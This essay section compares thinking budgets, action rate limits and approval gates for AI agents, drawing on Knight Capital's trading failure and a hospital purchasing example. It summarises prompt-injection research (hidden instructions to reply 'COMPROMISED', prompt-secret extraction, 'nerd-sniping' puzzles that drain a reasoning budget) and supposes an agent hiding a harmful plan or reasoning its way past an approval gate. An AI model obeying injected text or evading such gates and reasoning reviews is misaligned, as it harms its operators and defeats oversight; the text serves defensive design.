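More time doesn't help if people ignore the warnings. On the morning of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so an extra day would probably have made no difference.

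### The risks side by side

| Risk | Thinking limit | Action limit | What neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Almost nothing, unless it happens to delay the actions | Stops the damage early if it acts automatically on count or size | Find the fault, or stop several firms' systems from setting one another off |
| Patient planning | Reduces new planning if the budget covers notes and helpers | Gives overseers time to review each step | Remove learned skill, or expose an agent that is waiting |
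| AI research inside a developer | Slows research if the cap covers the whole company | Little, apart from a gate on large training runs | Stop human ideas or progress at other companies |
| Harm by volume | Reduces tailored messages but not copied ones | Works if all copies share one cap | Count actions across unrelated operators |
| Irreversible act | Little, and may make accidents more likely | A gate or size cap can prevent it, but a rate limit can't | Make a careless approver careful |
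| Persuasive message | Little if the skill is already in the weights | Several independent approvals protect critical systems | Protect people who can act on the message alone |
| Too many requests | A budget alone can add requests, while a speed cap can reduce them | An interval reduces requests and a narrow gate reduces them more | Make people read the warnings |

### Less thinking can make a model easier to manipulate

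A limit on thinking can make an AI less accurate, as the tests with a paused clock showed. It can also make the model less resistant to attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material the model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker filled the passage with material meant to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up facts on a web page that contained hidden instructions to reply "COMPROMISED".

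More reasoning reduced the success rate of many of the attacks, often to nearly zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks or told them what to expect. But in some tests, the first small increases in reasoning helped the attacker, perhaps because the model needs some computation to carry out the attacker's instructions. More reasoning also didn't reliably prevent misuse when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find a wording that didn't clearly break them.

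Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on twelve smaller open models, using a method very close to a thinking budget. When a model reached its limit, they cut off the reasoning and asked for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at protecting a secret contained in its prompt rose from around 60% to 80%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed.

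The benefit depended on the attacker seeing only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted what the models wrote in their reasoning, longer reasoning was worse. One 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning was free of injected material about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but under 20% of the time at 16,000. Part of the reason is that a longer chain has more chances to reveal something it shouldn't. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, a 100-token chain will reveal something about 1% of the time and a 16,000-token chain about 80% of the time. If a model can use tools while it reasons, this matters even when the reasoning is hidden, because the model may act on a bad idea before it finishes reasoning.

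*Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the benefit of extra reasoning also shrinks against stronger attackers, such as those who can use the model's gradients to design an attack, but argues that more computation can still help against them.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in an agent's response to an injection was already settled when the agent read it. Without reasoning, the agent's situation at that moment largely decided whether it obeyed. Switching reasoning on reduced the settled share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the estimate is imprecise (range 0.09 to 0.46). So while reasoning, the agent can move toward obeying the injection or away from it. In most runs where the agent obeyed, it had discussed the injection early on, so noticing an attack didn't guarantee resisting it.

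For at least some products, dedicated safeguards now matter far more than how long the model reasons. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8. With reasoning on and no safeguards, attackers hijacked it in 31.5% of attempts. Safeguards cut that to 0.5%, and to zero when reasoning was also off. The difference between 0.5% and zero is too small to show that reasoning does harm, but it also doesn't show that a well-protected agent needs more of it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, though attackers still had a 2% success rate after fifteen tries in a more general test.

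Capping the reasoning of a small, unprotected model is therefore likely to make it easier to hijack. The cap may have almost no such effect on a model with strong safeguards.

### Slower action and competition

Limiting how fast an AI acts does the most harm when events move quickly. An agent that defends a computer network is little use if it must pause for ten minutes between blocking one intruder and the next. Exempting all actions that stop or undo something could be dangerous, since Knight's disastrous fix was an attempt to undo something. It would be safer to exempt only a complete halt that staff had tested beforehand.

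Competition makes both limits hard to keep. A company that limits its agents is slower than a rival that doesn't, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode approval gates because they cause delays. Countries face the same problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. On those figures, the United States could slow down alone for a while and keep its lead, but not indefinitely.

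A rule that covers every competitor removes the disadvantage, though it still needs enforcement. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applied to Knight and its rivals. Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if its router malfunctioned. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's 2013 announcement. That was less than 3% of what the failure had cost. A firm that bears most of the damage from its own mistakes has a strong reason to prevent the next one whatever the penalty, but an AI company whose agents mostly harm other people has less reason to.

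### Substitutes or complements?

When an agent's thinking speed determines how fast it acts, either limit can replace the other, because a cap on tokens per second also slows its actions. In most other cases the two limits work better together. A long interval between actions leaves the agent time to plan, but a thinking budget can restrict that planning. A tight budget lets the agent act sooner unless a minimum interval prevents it.

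Luuk's simulation roughly indicates the effect of combining the two limits. In the digital setting, authorization delays added 41 units to the strong agent's time, and replacing it with an ordinary agent added about 80. Doing both added about 136, slightly more than the sum of the two. The comparison is only suggestive, because a thinking limit might not turn a strong agent into an ordinary one, and the simulated agents had no harmful plans.

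### A design that combines them

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to buy routine supplies. The agent may start helper copies, all of which share the same limits:

- **Thinking budget:** 20,000 tokens for any one decision and 400,000 a day in total, including helpers and notes.
- **Interval:** ten minutes between orders, with no order above €2,000. The hospital's ordering system enforces this, so it also covers orders sent by scripts.
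- **Gate:** a member of staff must approve larger orders, payments to new suppliers, long contracts and any deletion of records. If nobody answers, the system refuses.

If staff can stop the agent within an hour of the first bad order, at most seven orders get through, worth €14,000. But over an unattended weekend of 60 hours, the loss could reach about €720,000, so the hospital should also set a daily spending limit.

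The budget allows an average of about 2,800 tokens per order if the agent buys something every ten minutes. It can use fewer tokens on an order for gloves and more on choosing between two suppliers of a drug. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 20 hours to read a full day's reasoning, so staff read a random 5%, which takes an hour. If a harmful plan shows up in one decision a day, they have a 79% chance of reading it within 30 days. This assumes that the agent's written reasoning reveals the plan and that the reader recognises it, and neither is certain.

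If the gate receives eight requests a day and each takes ten minutes, the hospital needs one hour and twenty minutes of staff time a day. A hospital can spare that much time if it keeps the list of gated actions short.

Each part limits a risk that the other two leave open. Without the budget, a single copy running at 100 tokens per second could generate 8.6 million tokens a day, plenty to work out how to get past the gate. Without the interval, an agent that used 500 tokens on each order could place 800 orders, worth €1.6 million, in just over an hour. Without the gate, the agent could delete the purchasing records with its first command.

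The limits also give attackers something to exploit. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that an attacker might trap a reasoning model in unproductive thought, which they call nerd-sniping. A malicious supplier could put a puzzle in its catalogue to use up the agent's thinking budget. The cap on each decision limits the waste from one puzzle to a twentieth of the day's budget. At the cap, the agent should hold the order and ask a person, because acting on half-finished reasoning could make it easier to fool. Enough puzzles would still produce more requests than people could review, so the hospital would also want to block any supplier whose pages repeatedly cause this.

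Urgent purchases need a separate route. If a patient needs an expensive antidote at three in the morning, the gate will block the order unless someone is on call. The simplest solution is to let the night pharmacist place the order by hand, as pharmacists did before the hospital had an agent.
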